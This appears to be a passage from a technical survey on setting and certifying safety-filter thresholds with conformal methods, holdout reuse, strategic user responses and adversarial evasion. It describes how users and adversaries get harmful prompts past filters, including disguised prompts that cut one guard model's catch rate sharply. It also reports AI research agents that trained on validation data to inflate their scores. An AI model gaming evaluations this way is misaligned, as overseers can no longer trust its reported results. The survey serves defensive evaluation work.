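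The digest proves when the plan existed, but not what the developer had already seen. A developer could try 20 seeds, then commit to the one that gives the most lenient result. To prevent this, the plan can specify that the seed will come from a public event after the commitment, such as a named lottery draw. The shared grid that Papamichalis and colleagues use for rounding needs the same precaution. A custodian should also withhold the calibration labels from the developer until the developer has published the digest.

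A developer could also commit to 20 plans and reveal only the one that succeeded, since the other digests look like random strings. The custodian therefore needs to log every attempt. Each calibration or test gets a number, the digest of its plan and a result, and failed or abandoned runs stay in the log. If each entry also contains the digest of the one before, nobody can delete or edit an old entry without changing all the later ones.

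The log supplies the numbers needed for the corrections. If it shows 20 calibrations, the developer should have used roughly the 83rd smallest score each time instead of the 100th. But the log covers only the data that the custodian controls. If the developer has a private copy of the calibration prompts, cryptography will not reveal any practice calibrations run on that copy.

### Spending an error budget over successive versions

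Developers update their models, and each new version needs a new test. With a 5% chance of wrongly passing each time, the chance of at least one mistake keeps growing. A tester who wants to limit it to 5% over the filter's whole life can treat delta as a budget. One convenient rule gives version t the following share:

delta for version t = delta / (t × (t + 1))

The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the budget never runs out, however many versions there are. With 1,000 fresh harmful prompts for each version, an alpha of 10% and a total delta of 5%, the limits are:

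| Version | Delta for this version | Misses allowed | Chance that a filter with an 8% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 81 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 77 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 72 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 69 | 11% |

If the tester knows there will be at most ten versions, equal shares of 0.5% allow each version 75 misses. Either way, later versions need a lower miss rate or a larger test to have a good chance of passing.

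Reusing the same 1,000 prompts is harder to justify, because each new version may depend on the results of earlier tests. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if the earlier answers could have taken at most N forms, reuse multiplies the chance of error by at most N. Ten pass-or-fail answers can take 1,024 forms, so the eleventh test needs its share of delta divided by 1,024. If the tester also reports the number of misses each time, the answers can take about 10³⁰ forms, and the correction becomes impractical.

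The limits in the table still apply when every version faces the same prompts if the tester says only "fail" until a version passes, then retires the holdout, and the developer learns nothing else about it. The developer can reach the tenth test only by failing nine times, so the tenth version is the same whatever the details of the holdout.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, extend the counting to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, a system proposes K changes, and a test on a fixed evaluation set decides whether to adopt one. The system learns only which change won, if any. Before round t, with p changes already adopted, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds out of t − 1. Their method, REUSE, gives each comparison this share of the budget:

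delta / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

That is about 3 in 10 million in the tenth round, if the total delta is 5%, each round has one proposal, and three changes have been adopted.

They tested REUSE on a program that classifies types of forest cover. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and they used 2,000 examples to decide which to keep. Over 30 runs, always adopting the change with the best score led to about 390 adoptions, 75 of which didn't improve accuracy on separate data. REUSE led to about 96 adoptions, all of which improved accuracy. Both approaches produced final programs about seven percentage points more accurate than the original.

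An equal split of the budget over all 1,600 possible comparisons also made no mistakes, but it adopted so few changes that accuracy rose by only 2.35 points. REUSE gives each first-round comparison a share 50 times as large, so it can adopt big early improvements. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using the budget early than for the need to count histories.

### Thresholdout

Two older mechanisms let developers keep asking questions about one holdout by limiting what the answers reveal. Dwork and colleagues call theirs Thresholdout. In the running example, the developer would have full access to the design set and could ask for the miss rate of any configuration. The mechanism has a fixed margin, say four percentage points, and a budget of B corrections. For each question it does the following:

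1. Calculate the miss rate on the design set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than the margin plus some random noise, return the design-set rate.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout rate plus fresh noise, and reduce the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

If a developer's configurations don't overfit, the developer learns almost nothing about the holdout, because the answers come from data they already have. When a configuration does overfit, the noise hides the influence of any single holdout prompt. This property, called differential privacy, prevents the developer from gradually fitting the filter to the holdout.

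Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, all m answers are within τ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided that the number of holdout examples is at least of order:

(log(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B × log(log(m/β)/τ))}

The guarantee depends on the number of questions only through its logarithm, so that number can be very large. Corrections are limited much more tightly, and their number must grow more slowly than the square of the holdout size.

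However, the theorem's constants are so large that it requires about 5.5 million holdout prompts for 100 questions, a tolerance of five percentage points, β = 0.05 and a budget of just one correction. If the developer had fixed all 100 questions in advance, about 1,700 would be enough. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their experiment used less noise than the proof requires.

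In that experiment, an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes that were pure noise. The analyst kept 500 attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. The ordinary holdout estimated the classifier's accuracy at over 63%, though its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the estimate was off by no more than about the four-point margin. When 20 attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

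### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a mechanism for competition leaderboards that only has to track the best result so far. The organiser chooses a step size η and compares each new submission's error on the holdout with the published best. If the new error is lower by more than η, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the published figure stays the same.

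Errors lie between 0 and 1, so the published figure can improve only about 1/η times. That limits the number of possible histories, and the same counting argument gives a bound. After t submissions, the published figure differs from the true best error by more than ε + η with probability at most:

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × log(4t/η) + 1)

With the best choice of η, the error grows only as the cube root of log(kn)/n for k submissions and n examples, whereas it can grow like √(k/n) on an ordinary leaderboard that publishes every score. Even with this slower growth, an organiser needs about 40,000 examples to guarantee that the published figure after 100 submissions is within ten percentage points of the truth, with η = 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure.

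Blum and Hardt attacked a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The attacker submits random answers to a yes-or-no task, keeps those that score better than half and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, an ordinary leaderboard soon reported an error far too low for what were still random guesses. The Ladder's reported error stayed close to the true error, because each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's own method.

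Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use an even stricter ladder, which reveals only whether a submission beat the previous best. With 1,000 examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there is 95% confidence that the measured error of every model that sets a new best is close to its true error, within 5.3 percentage points for the first and 10.5 for the seventh. When AI research agents received only this one-bit feedback on eight machine-learning tasks, their models did as well on separate data as those of agents that saw the full scores, or slightly better.

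Users can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the number of test examples grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt describe a more cautious design that doesn't assume one account per person. The organiser runs a separate copy of the mechanism for each place on the leaderboard, instead of each team, and checks every new submission against the places in descending order.

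Reporting several measures also weakens the protection. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study benchmarks that let users weight several criteria freely. A submission can then be the best under some weighting even when it doesn't improve the overall score, so more submissions reveal information about the test set. The required test set size still grows only with log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but it grows like √k if the number of criteria grows like log k.

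They attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks with systems that sent each question to one of two models at random, and then combined the best of these systems. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, the attacker's system ranked first on the test questions but not on fresh ones in an average of 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard also showed every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. A safety report that lists miss rates for ten kinds of harm gives a developer similar opportunities.

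### Why repeated testing has often done little harm

Machine-learning researchers have reused test sets for years, with less damage than the theory allows. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests and found little overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or splits that weren't random.

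*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11% to 14% lower, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The researchers therefore attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of reuse of the old test set.

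In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to compare deliberately choosing settings on the test set with choosing them on separate validation data. With 30 settings to choose from, the two methods gave equal test accuracy in 48% of runs on one image benchmark and 13% on a language task. In 20 of 24 cases, the average gain from tuning on the test set was smaller than the normal variation between runs. They suggest that researchers should report such tuning openly instead of treating it as a scandal.

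The explanation Bertran and colleagues offer is that successful methods are simple to describe. They condensed their research agents' strategies into prompts of at most 32 tokens and gave these to new agents that had never seen the validation results. The new agents came close to or beat the original performance in 38 of 41 cases. A message that short can't carry much information about the quirks of a particular test set.

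This evidence is weaker when a developer wants to game the test. Kaggle awards its prizes on the private scores, so contestants who overfit the public ones hurt their own chances. A developer who needs a certificate from a reused holdout has an incentive to overfit it. Stable rankings aren't enough for a threshold either, because the guarantee concerns the error rate itself. An 11% fall in accuracy would make a filter miss a 10% error target even if the order of models stayed the same.

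In another part of their experiments, Bertran and colleagues told their agents to maximise validation accuracy at all costs and let them see the validation examples. Some tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test data, accuracy reached 99% to 100%.

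*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) gives a similar result for language models. Small models deliberately trained on the benchmark's questions scored up to 92.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the best model on the public leaderboard at the time scored 80.9%. These are extreme cases, but they suggest that keeping the test data secret matters more than strictly limiting the number of honest tests.

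### Changes to medical devices

A manufacturer that plans to retrain the AI in a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The plan describes the changes, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their likely effects (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The current version of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and isn't legally binding.

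Under the FDA's final December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, test data should be independent of the manufacturer's training and tuning data and should generally come from different sites, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. Patients at one hospital share equipment, staff and record-keeping habits, so separating data by site serves the same purpose as keeping attack templates together.

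The plan also works like a commitment, because the regulator holds a dated copy. The trade publication Healthcare Dive describes one of the FDA's examples, an intensive-care alarm that warns when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the alarm on more data to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. Before updating the device, it would have to show by testing that false alarms had fallen significantly.

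Repeated testing can undermine the guarantee even when the test set is independent of the training data. If the manufacturer retrains the alarm, fails the test, adjusts the alarm and tries again on the same patients, the test set gradually becomes part of the design process. A plan that allows four attempts could give each one a delta of 1.25% and either require new patients every time or keep the same patients and reveal only whether the alarm failed. Testing for both fewer false alarms and no more missed emergencies doesn't require a further correction. An update must pass both tests to go ahead, so a bad update would have to pass at least one test that it should fail. Each test can therefore use the full 1.25%.

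## What happens when users change their behaviour in response to the threshold?

A developer can follow every data-splitting rule and still get a miss rate above the target, because launching the filter changes the prompts that people send. When the filter blocks a prompt, the user may reword it and try again. The calibration prompts date from before the launch, so they include none of these rewordings.

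Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Perdomo and colleagues describe such reactions with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the population that results from deploying a model with settings θ. The filter's relevant setting is its threshold, t. The developer calibrates on the old population, but after launch the filter runs on D(t).

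### People just above the threshold

Suppose that harmful prompts have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. With plenty of calibration data, a target miss rate of 10% gives a threshold of 10. Suppose also that users can lower a blocked prompt's score by a third by rewording it, and do so whenever that would get it through. A prompt that originally scored 12 now scores 8. Every prompt that originally scored below 15 gets through, so the miss rate is 15%. The guarantee still holds for the population of prompts from before the launch, but users now send different prompts.

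The developer can respond by recalibrating on harmful prompts collected since the launch. Prompts that used to score between 10 and 15 now score between 6.7 and 10, so 10% of all harmful prompts score below 8, and the developer lowers the threshold to 8. Users then react to the new threshold as they did to the old one, so prompts that originally scored up to 12 get through and the miss rate is 12%. The next recalibration lowers the threshold to 7.2, and the miss rate is 10.8% after users adapt again.

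Each new threshold would have met the target if users hadn't reacted to it. In this example, recalibration changes the threshold from t to 4 + 0.4t, so it approaches 6.67. At that point the miss rate is exactly 10% and recalibrating changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call a model with this property performatively stable. The miss rate stays above the target until the threshold reaches that point.

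### When recalibration never settles

Other reactions can keep the threshold moving forever. Suppose that half of the harmful prompts come from skilled users, whose subtle prompts score between 0 and 50, and the rest score between 50 and 100. The skilled users leave for another service unless at least a quarter of their prompts get through. At a threshold of 10 only a fifth do, so they leave. The developer recalibrates on the remaining prompts and gets a threshold of 55. The skilled users come back, and now all of their prompts get through, along with a tenth of everyone else's, for a miss rate of 55%. Recalibrating returns the threshold to 10, and the cycle starts again. If the developer had left the threshold at 10, the miss rate would never have exceeded 10%.

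Perdomo and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. With repeated retraining, the model's prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with one clear minimum) and the population reacts weakly enough to changes in the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. A stable model isn't necessarily the best one, since a different model might lead to a population that is easier to predict.

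Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, found a similar condition for robots that plan their paths around each other. A robot that keeps a larger safety distance changes how the others move, so the data used to calibrate that distance go out of date. Repeated recalibration converges if the sensitivity of the robots' movements to the safety distance, multiplied by the sensitivity of the calibrated distance to their movements, is less than 1. In simulations with two or three robots, this recalibration improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

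Users' reactions also increase the amount of data a developer needs. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies the coverage that conformal methods can guarantee at a stable point. It describes the strength of the reaction with a constant L. When the model changes, the total variation distance between the old and new populations is at most L times the distance between the old and new models.

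Suppose the average outcome is a + L × the prediction. The stable prediction is then a / (1 − L), so any error in estimating a is multiplied by 1/(1 − L). To offset this, the developer needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, or 4 times as much when L is 0.5 and 100 times when L is 0.9. In simulations, keeping the excess error below two percentage points took about 200 examples when users did not react. The fitted formula gives about 1,300 when L is 0.7.

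If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee useful prediction sets for every such population, however much data the developer collects. The proof compares one population where the true probability of an event is always slightly above the model's prediction with another where it is always slightly below. Retraining pushes the predictions towards 1 in the first population and towards 0 in the second, but the data look so alike that the developer can't tell which population they came from. The value of L depends on the units used to measure the distance between models, so the limit of 1 has a clear meaning only when the model's output is a probability, as it is in this proof. The limit doesn't apply directly to a threshold on an arbitrary score.

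### Relaxing a safe threshold in steps

Ordinary recalibration starts with a threshold that is too lenient and corrects it after users have reacted. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start from the other side. Their method begins with a threshold so cautious that it causes no errors, which for the filter means blocking everything. In each round, the developer collects a fresh labelled sample under the current threshold, then raises the threshold as far as this condition allows:

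empirical loss + confidence width + tau × step size ≤ alpha

The empirical loss is the share of newly collected harmful prompts that would get through at the proposed threshold. The confidence width allows for sampling error. The last term allows for users' reaction to the change, and equals tau, a number the developer chooses, times the distance the threshold moves. The developer deploys the new threshold, collects another sample once users have reacted, and repeats the process until the permitted step is smaller than a preset minimum.

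Whether the reserve is large enough depends on the sensitivity constant, gamma. Suppose the developer moves the deployed threshold by one unit, and the population reacts. Gamma is the most that this reaction can change the expected loss, measured at any one fixed threshold. (Li and colleagues define it through the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of losses, which for a yes-or-no loss is just the difference in error rates.) The miss rate after users have reacted therefore satisfies:

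miss rate after the reaction ≤ miss rate before the reaction + gamma × step size

By the sampling bound and the step condition, the first term on the right is at most alpha − tau × step size. The total is then at most alpha − (tau − gamma) × step size, which is no more than alpha if tau is at least gamma.

In the example where users can lower a score by a third, gamma is 1.5 percentage points per point of score. The figures below compare ordinary recalibration with the stepwise method at tau = 1.5, ignoring sampling error.

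| Round | Threshold, ordinary recalibration | Miss rate after users react | Threshold, stepwise method | Miss rate after users react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 15.0% | 4.0 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 8.0 | 12.0% | 6.4 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 7.2 | 10.8% | 6.7 | 10.0% |

Both methods approach the same threshold, but only the stepwise method meets the target in every round.

Li and colleagues prove three guarantees that hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − delta. Each new threshold has an expected loss of at most alpha in the population from just before the change. Its expected loss is also at most alpha after the population has reacted. The final threshold isn't needlessly strict, because its expected loss is at least alpha − Δalpha, where the developer chooses the tolerance Δalpha.

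The tolerance can't be arbitrarily small, because the minimum step is:

minimum step = (Δalpha − 2 × confidence width) / (2 × tau)

The minimum step has to be positive, so Δalpha must be more than twice the confidence width. A larger tau makes the minimum step smaller and allows more rounds. The rounds split delta equally, so more rounds mean a wider confidence width. If no combination of minimum step and number of rounds works, the method returns the starting threshold, and the filter keeps blocking everything.

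With 1,000 harmful prompts per round, at most 100 rounds and delta = 0.05, the confidence width is nearly three percentage points, so the filter would tend to stop at a miss rate of about 7%. Each round also needs 1,000 newly labelled harmful prompts, including some that got past the filter unnoticed.

### Why the data don't reveal gamma

A calibration set shows how people behave under one threshold, but gamma depends on how they would behave under every other threshold too. Comparing two past deployments gives only a lower limit on gamma, because the strongest reaction may happen at thresholds that nobody has tried. Li and colleagues advise using knowledge of the problem to choose a high enough tau.

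A developer who wants a permissive filter quickly could therefore pick a tau that is too small, and the first calibration set would not reveal the problem. In the filter example, tau = 0.2 allows a first step to a threshold of 8.3, where the miss rate after users react is 12.5%. The method can't correct this, because its rule never makes the threshold more cautious. It would stop in the next round and return 8.3, whereas ordinary recalibration would keep lowering the threshold. But the next round's sample would show a miss rate above 10%, and a sensible developer would take that as evidence that tau was too small and start again with a larger one.

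*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a related method for AI agents that doesn't need gamma. The method also starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how far a new policy can depart from it. The developer can calculate exactly how the agent's own choices would change, so the method can correct for that shift. But the guarantee assumes the situations the agent meets stay the same, so it doesn't cover people who change their requests because of the new policy.

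### The credit-scoring experiment

Li and colleagues tested their method on a public dataset of about 150,000 borrowers, around 10,000 of whom had fallen seriously behind on payments. A simple model predicted each applicant's probability of falling seriously behind. The system automatically accepted applicants whose predicted risk was below a threshold and sent the rest to a human reviewer. The loss was the share of all applicants whom the system accepted automatically and who later fell seriously behind.

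The experiment simulated the applicants' responses. Each applicant lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 if that was enough to get accepted, and otherwise did nothing. Their chance of repaying stayed the same. The experiment used a roughly balanced subset of the data, 2,000 samples per round, a delta of 0.1, an alpha of 0.3 and a tolerance of 0.082. This alpha is lenient because only about 43% of the applicants in the subset fell behind, so a loss of 0.3 means accepting roughly 70% of those who did.

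Li and colleagues could calculate an upper limit on gamma because they wrote the response rule themselves. A small change in the threshold affects only applicants near one particular score. Gamma is therefore at most the share of applicants who fall behind (0.432) times the highest density of their predicted risks (3.20), or 1.38. A real lender wouldn't know the response rule, so it couldn't do this calculation.

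With tau above 1.38, the final loss stayed between alpha − Δalpha and alpha. With tau at 1 or 2, almost no runs fell outside that range, although delta was set to allow 10%. Several values of tau below 1.38 also worked, and the failure rate didn't exceed 10% until tau fell to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2. The limit on gamma covers the strongest possible reaction at any threshold, but the reactions that mattered in this simulation were weaker. Larger values of tau gave smaller steps and more rounds.

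A second version of the method limits tail risk instead of the average loss. Only 6.4% of applicants in the full dataset fall behind, so the average loss is small even for a reckless lender. Li and colleagues controlled the average of the worst 10% of losses, and assigned a random loss between 0 and 1 to each applicant who fell behind. Because this measure counts only the worst tenth of cases, a reaction can affect it up to ten times as much as the ordinary average. Tau must therefore be at least ten times gamma. Gamma was at most 0.205 here, so a tau of 2.05 was enough.

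With an alpha of 0.25 and a tolerance of 0.12, the method again kept the final risk within its limits. But it needed 10,000 samples per round, because most applicants repay and so provide no information about the size of the losses.

### Guarding against a known set of responses

A developer who can predict how people will respond to the threshold can allow for those responses before they happen. In *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025) have the developer list the possible responses and calibrate against the worst of them. For the filter, the developer would find the lowest score that any listed rewording could give each of the 1,000 harmful prompts, then set the threshold at the 100th smallest of these 1,000 scores.

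The rank argument works as before, because the lowest reachable score of a new prompt is exchangeable with those of the calibration prompts. There is at least a 90% chance that the filter catches a new harmful prompt whichever listed rewording its author uses. In the example, each prompt's lowest reachable score is two thirds of its original score, so the threshold is about 6.7. The developer gets the stable threshold from a single calibration, using only pre-launch data.

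This depends on predicting the responses correctly. If users can actually halve their scores, a threshold of 6.7 lets through everything that originally scored below 13.3, and the miss rate is 13.3%. If they can lower their scores by a third but only half of them do, the miss rate is 8.3%, and the filter blocks more harmless prompts than necessary. Mahrous and Di Pietro similarly argue that sets which allow for the worst response may be unnecessarily wide when the actual response is milder.

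The method also assumes that a response changes the input but not the correct answer. This is reasonable when someone disguises a harmful request, but not when a loan applicant pays off debts to get a better score and becomes a safer borrower as a result. Csillag and colleagues also assume that the listed responses don't depend on the threshold, though they can depend on the score. A developer can get around this by listing the responses to every possible threshold, which makes the calibration more cautious.

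If the true response isn't on the list, coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between it and the closest listed response. This bound is often useless for responses without randomness, because two rewordings that differ by one word are at the maximum distance of 1. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend including some randomness in the listed responses.

They tested the method on nine datasets, again with simulated responses. The following results are for a 90% target and responses that weigh the benefit of fooling the model against the effort of changing the input. In the first task, students try to hide that they are likely to drop out of university, and in the second, spammers try to get past a filter. The "adapted" models had been retrained repeatedly on altered data.

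| Task | Model | Coverage, ordinary method | Coverage, strategic method | Extra labels per prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University dropout | Ordinary | 57% | 90% | 1.08 |
| University dropout | Adapted | 76% | 91% | 0.52 |
| Spam | Ordinary | 15% | 91% | 1.06 |
| Spam | Adapted | 40% | 90% | 0.38 |

Spam detection has only two possible labels, so an average increase of 1.06 is very large, and many of the sets would have given the user no information. Adapting the model beforehand cut the increase by about two thirds, but the ordinary method was still unsafe, with only 40% coverage.

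In another test, the simulated people put more or less effort into fooling the model than the calibration had assumed. Coverage still met the target when they put in less effort, but generally fell below it when they put in more, unless the calibration had already assumed a lot of effort.

### How much do people really adapt?

Both methods need an estimate of how people will react, and there is little direct evidence for AI systems. The best measurement comes from a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. They built a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones and paid them according to what a model inferred about them. For example, some participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as having a high income. The experiment imitates how lenders use phone data to set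 credit limits.

When participants learned how the decision rule worked, standard models performed 23% worse on average. Björkegren and colleagues also designed a rule that gives less weight to behaviour that is easy to change, and it performed only about 8% worse. To find out what was easy to change, they paid randomly chosen participants to alter particular habits. People changed their outgoing calls and texts more readily than their incoming ones, and texts more readily than calls. A developer could estimate gamma with similar experiments instead of guessing it.

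Björkegren and colleagues also cite evidence from welfare programmes. After a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, households under-reported owning them by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who was eligible for benefits, and the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. People had the same reason to cross this formula's cut-off as users have to cross an AI system's threshold.

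The evidence on chatbots is much thinner. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who asked ChatGPT why it was qualified for a job in a student residence. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got an outline, followed by a full sample answer. Other students gave up after a refusal. These refusals concerned the system's limitations rather than safety, and the examples don't show how often people reword a refused request.

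In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a chatbot's correct answers, false answers and refusals. They were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. This suggests that people have a motive to try again after a refusal, but the experiment did not measure what they did next.

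No one seems to have published a measurement of how much a deployed safety filter's miss rate rises as ordinary users get used to it, or as determined attackers search for the lowest possible score. Even users who learn nothing about the filter can get harmful answers more often by rewording blocked prompts. If each version has an independent 10% chance of getting through, a user who tries three has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of succeeding at least once, while the miss rate per prompt stays at 10%. Companies could measure this from their own logs by counting how often a user whose harmful prompt was blocked later gets a reworded version through.

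## What can an adversary do after the threshold is fixed?

Once the threshold is fixed, an adversary can search for inputs that the filter gets wrong and reuse any that work. Ordinary users also reword blocked prompts, but they do it to get an answer. Researchers call the adversary's approach evasion. It changes only the inputs, whereas poisoning the calibration data moves the threshold.

The guarantee in the running example limits the miss rate when harmful prompts are drawn at random from the calibration population, but an adversary chooses which prompts to send. Suppose the filter misses every prompt of a rare kind that makes up one in 10,000 harmful prompts. Those misses add only 0.01 percentage points to the average miss rate, and there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 calibration prompts include none of that kind. An adversary who sends only prompts of that kind gets past the filter every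 time.

A stricter target doesn't solve this. The strictest threshold that 1,000 calibration prompts can support, short of blocking everything, is the lowest calibration score. Its average miss rate is about 0.1%, which is still ten times the rate that would result from missing every prompt of the rare kind. The total variation bound doesn't help either. The adversary's prompts have almost nothing in common with the calibration prompts, so the distance between the two populations is close to 1 and the bound allows a miss rate of 100%.

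If adversaries who always succeed send 5% of harmful prompts, the overall miss rate rises from 10% to 14.5%. Some kinds of harm require only one answer, so a miss rate that looks tolerable can still be too high.

Real filters have weak regions, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a way to find them by calculation instead of trial and error. For classifiers with a common type of final layer, the method can check a whole box-shaped region of that layer's inputs by evaluating only the worst point. The researchers trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, and every set of boxes they checked contained points that the classifier would wrongly pass. Some of these points may not correspond to any text a person could write, so they may not all be usable attacks.

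Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, gave LlamaGuard-8B, a model that screens prompts, 100 plainly worded harmful prompts and three disguised versions of each, made with types of attack that its training hadn't covered. It caught 72% of the plain prompts but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the three disguised sets. The model is old. The sample is also small, but these gaps are too large for sampling error to explain.

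### Allowing for the worst small change

If an adversary can change each input only by a limited amount, the developer can use the same calculation that Csillag and colleagues use for strategic users. The developer finds the lowest score that any permitted change could give each calibration prompt, then sets the threshold at the 100th smallest of these scores. This works even if the adversary knows the model and the threshold, because the calculation already allows for the adversary's best permitted change.

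Suppose again that harmful prompts have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If an adversary can lower any score by up to 5 points, the robust threshold is 5 instead of 10. The filter then misses 10% of harmful prompts under attack but only 5% when nobody attacks, so in the second case it blocks more harmless prompts than it needs to.

Researchers who study adversaries usually set a geometric limit rather than list the possible changes. The adversary may choose any input within some distance r of the original, a set called a perturbation ball. For images, the distance is often the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.125 is tiny, because a change of that size spread evenly over a 32 by 32 colour image alters each value by about half of one of the 255 brightness steps.

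The hard part is finding the worst score, because nobody can try every input in the ball. Gendler and colleagues proposed a solution in 2022 called randomised smoothed conformal prediction. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the copies' scores. The average changes slowly as the input changes, however erratic the underlying model is. If the noise has standard deviation σ and scores lie between 0 and 1, then:

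lowest possible average = Φ(Φ⁻¹(original average) − r/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, an input's average score of 0.50 can't fall below 0.31.

However, the formula needs the exact average over all possible noise, and a computer can only estimate it from a finite number of copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, showed that the 2022 method left out the error in this estimate, so its guarantee was invalid in practice. They use the estimate itself as the score, which keeps calibration and test cases exchangeable before the attack. Then they allow for sampling error twice, once for the original input and once for the altered one. With N copies, each allowance is:

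√(log(1/β) / (2N))

Each allowance fails with probability at most β, so the method also reduces the target error rate by 2β. With β = 0.001, the lowest possible score in the example drops from 0.31 to about 0.27 with 10,000 copies and to about 0.20 with 1,000.

The correction restores the guarantee but can make it useless. In tests on three image datasets, Yan and colleagues found that the corrected method often returned every possible label. The extra caution is roughly the threshold's shift multiplied by the density of scores near the threshold, so they transformed the scores to leave fewer near it. They also trained models specifically for this kind of calibration. Together, these changes made prediction sets up to 4.4 times smaller on CIFAR-10 and up to 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet.

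In their 2024 work on robust sets, Zargarbashi and colleagues tightened the bound by using the whole distribution of the noisy copies' scores. The earlier formula uses only the average, but an average of 0.50 could mean that every copy scores 0.50 or that half score 0 and half score 1. If every copy scores 0.50, a small change to the input can't lower the average, because almost every noisy version of the altered input must also score 0.50. If the scores are split between 0 and 1, the same change could lower the average to 0.31. The tighter bound gives smaller sets. On CIFAR-10, after correction for sampling error, the 2022 method's sets grew to almost all ten labels at large radii, while the new sets stayed small.

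They also showed that the developer can do most of the computation before deployment by calculating worst scores only for the calibration examples. Otherwise, the system has to calculate a bound for every possible label of every new input, which means 1,000 bounds per input on ImageNet.

All these guarantees still average over the original inputs. At a 10% target, up to a tenth of harmful prompts may have some permitted change that gets them through. An adversary who can choose the starting prompt can pick one of those.

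### Calibrating on attacked examples

An approach that takes less computation is to attack the calibration examples and calibrate on the attacked versions. If the adversary later uses the same attack at the same strength, the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases and the ordinary guarantee holds. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studies what happens when the strengths differ.

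Attack strength is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The following results are for one type of image model on CIFAR-10, with a coverage target of 90% and calibration images attacked at strength 8. Some of the models were also trained on attacked images.

| Attack strength in training | Coverage, test strength 2 | Coverage, test strength 8 | Coverage, test strength 14 | Average set size at strength 8, out of 10 |
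|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
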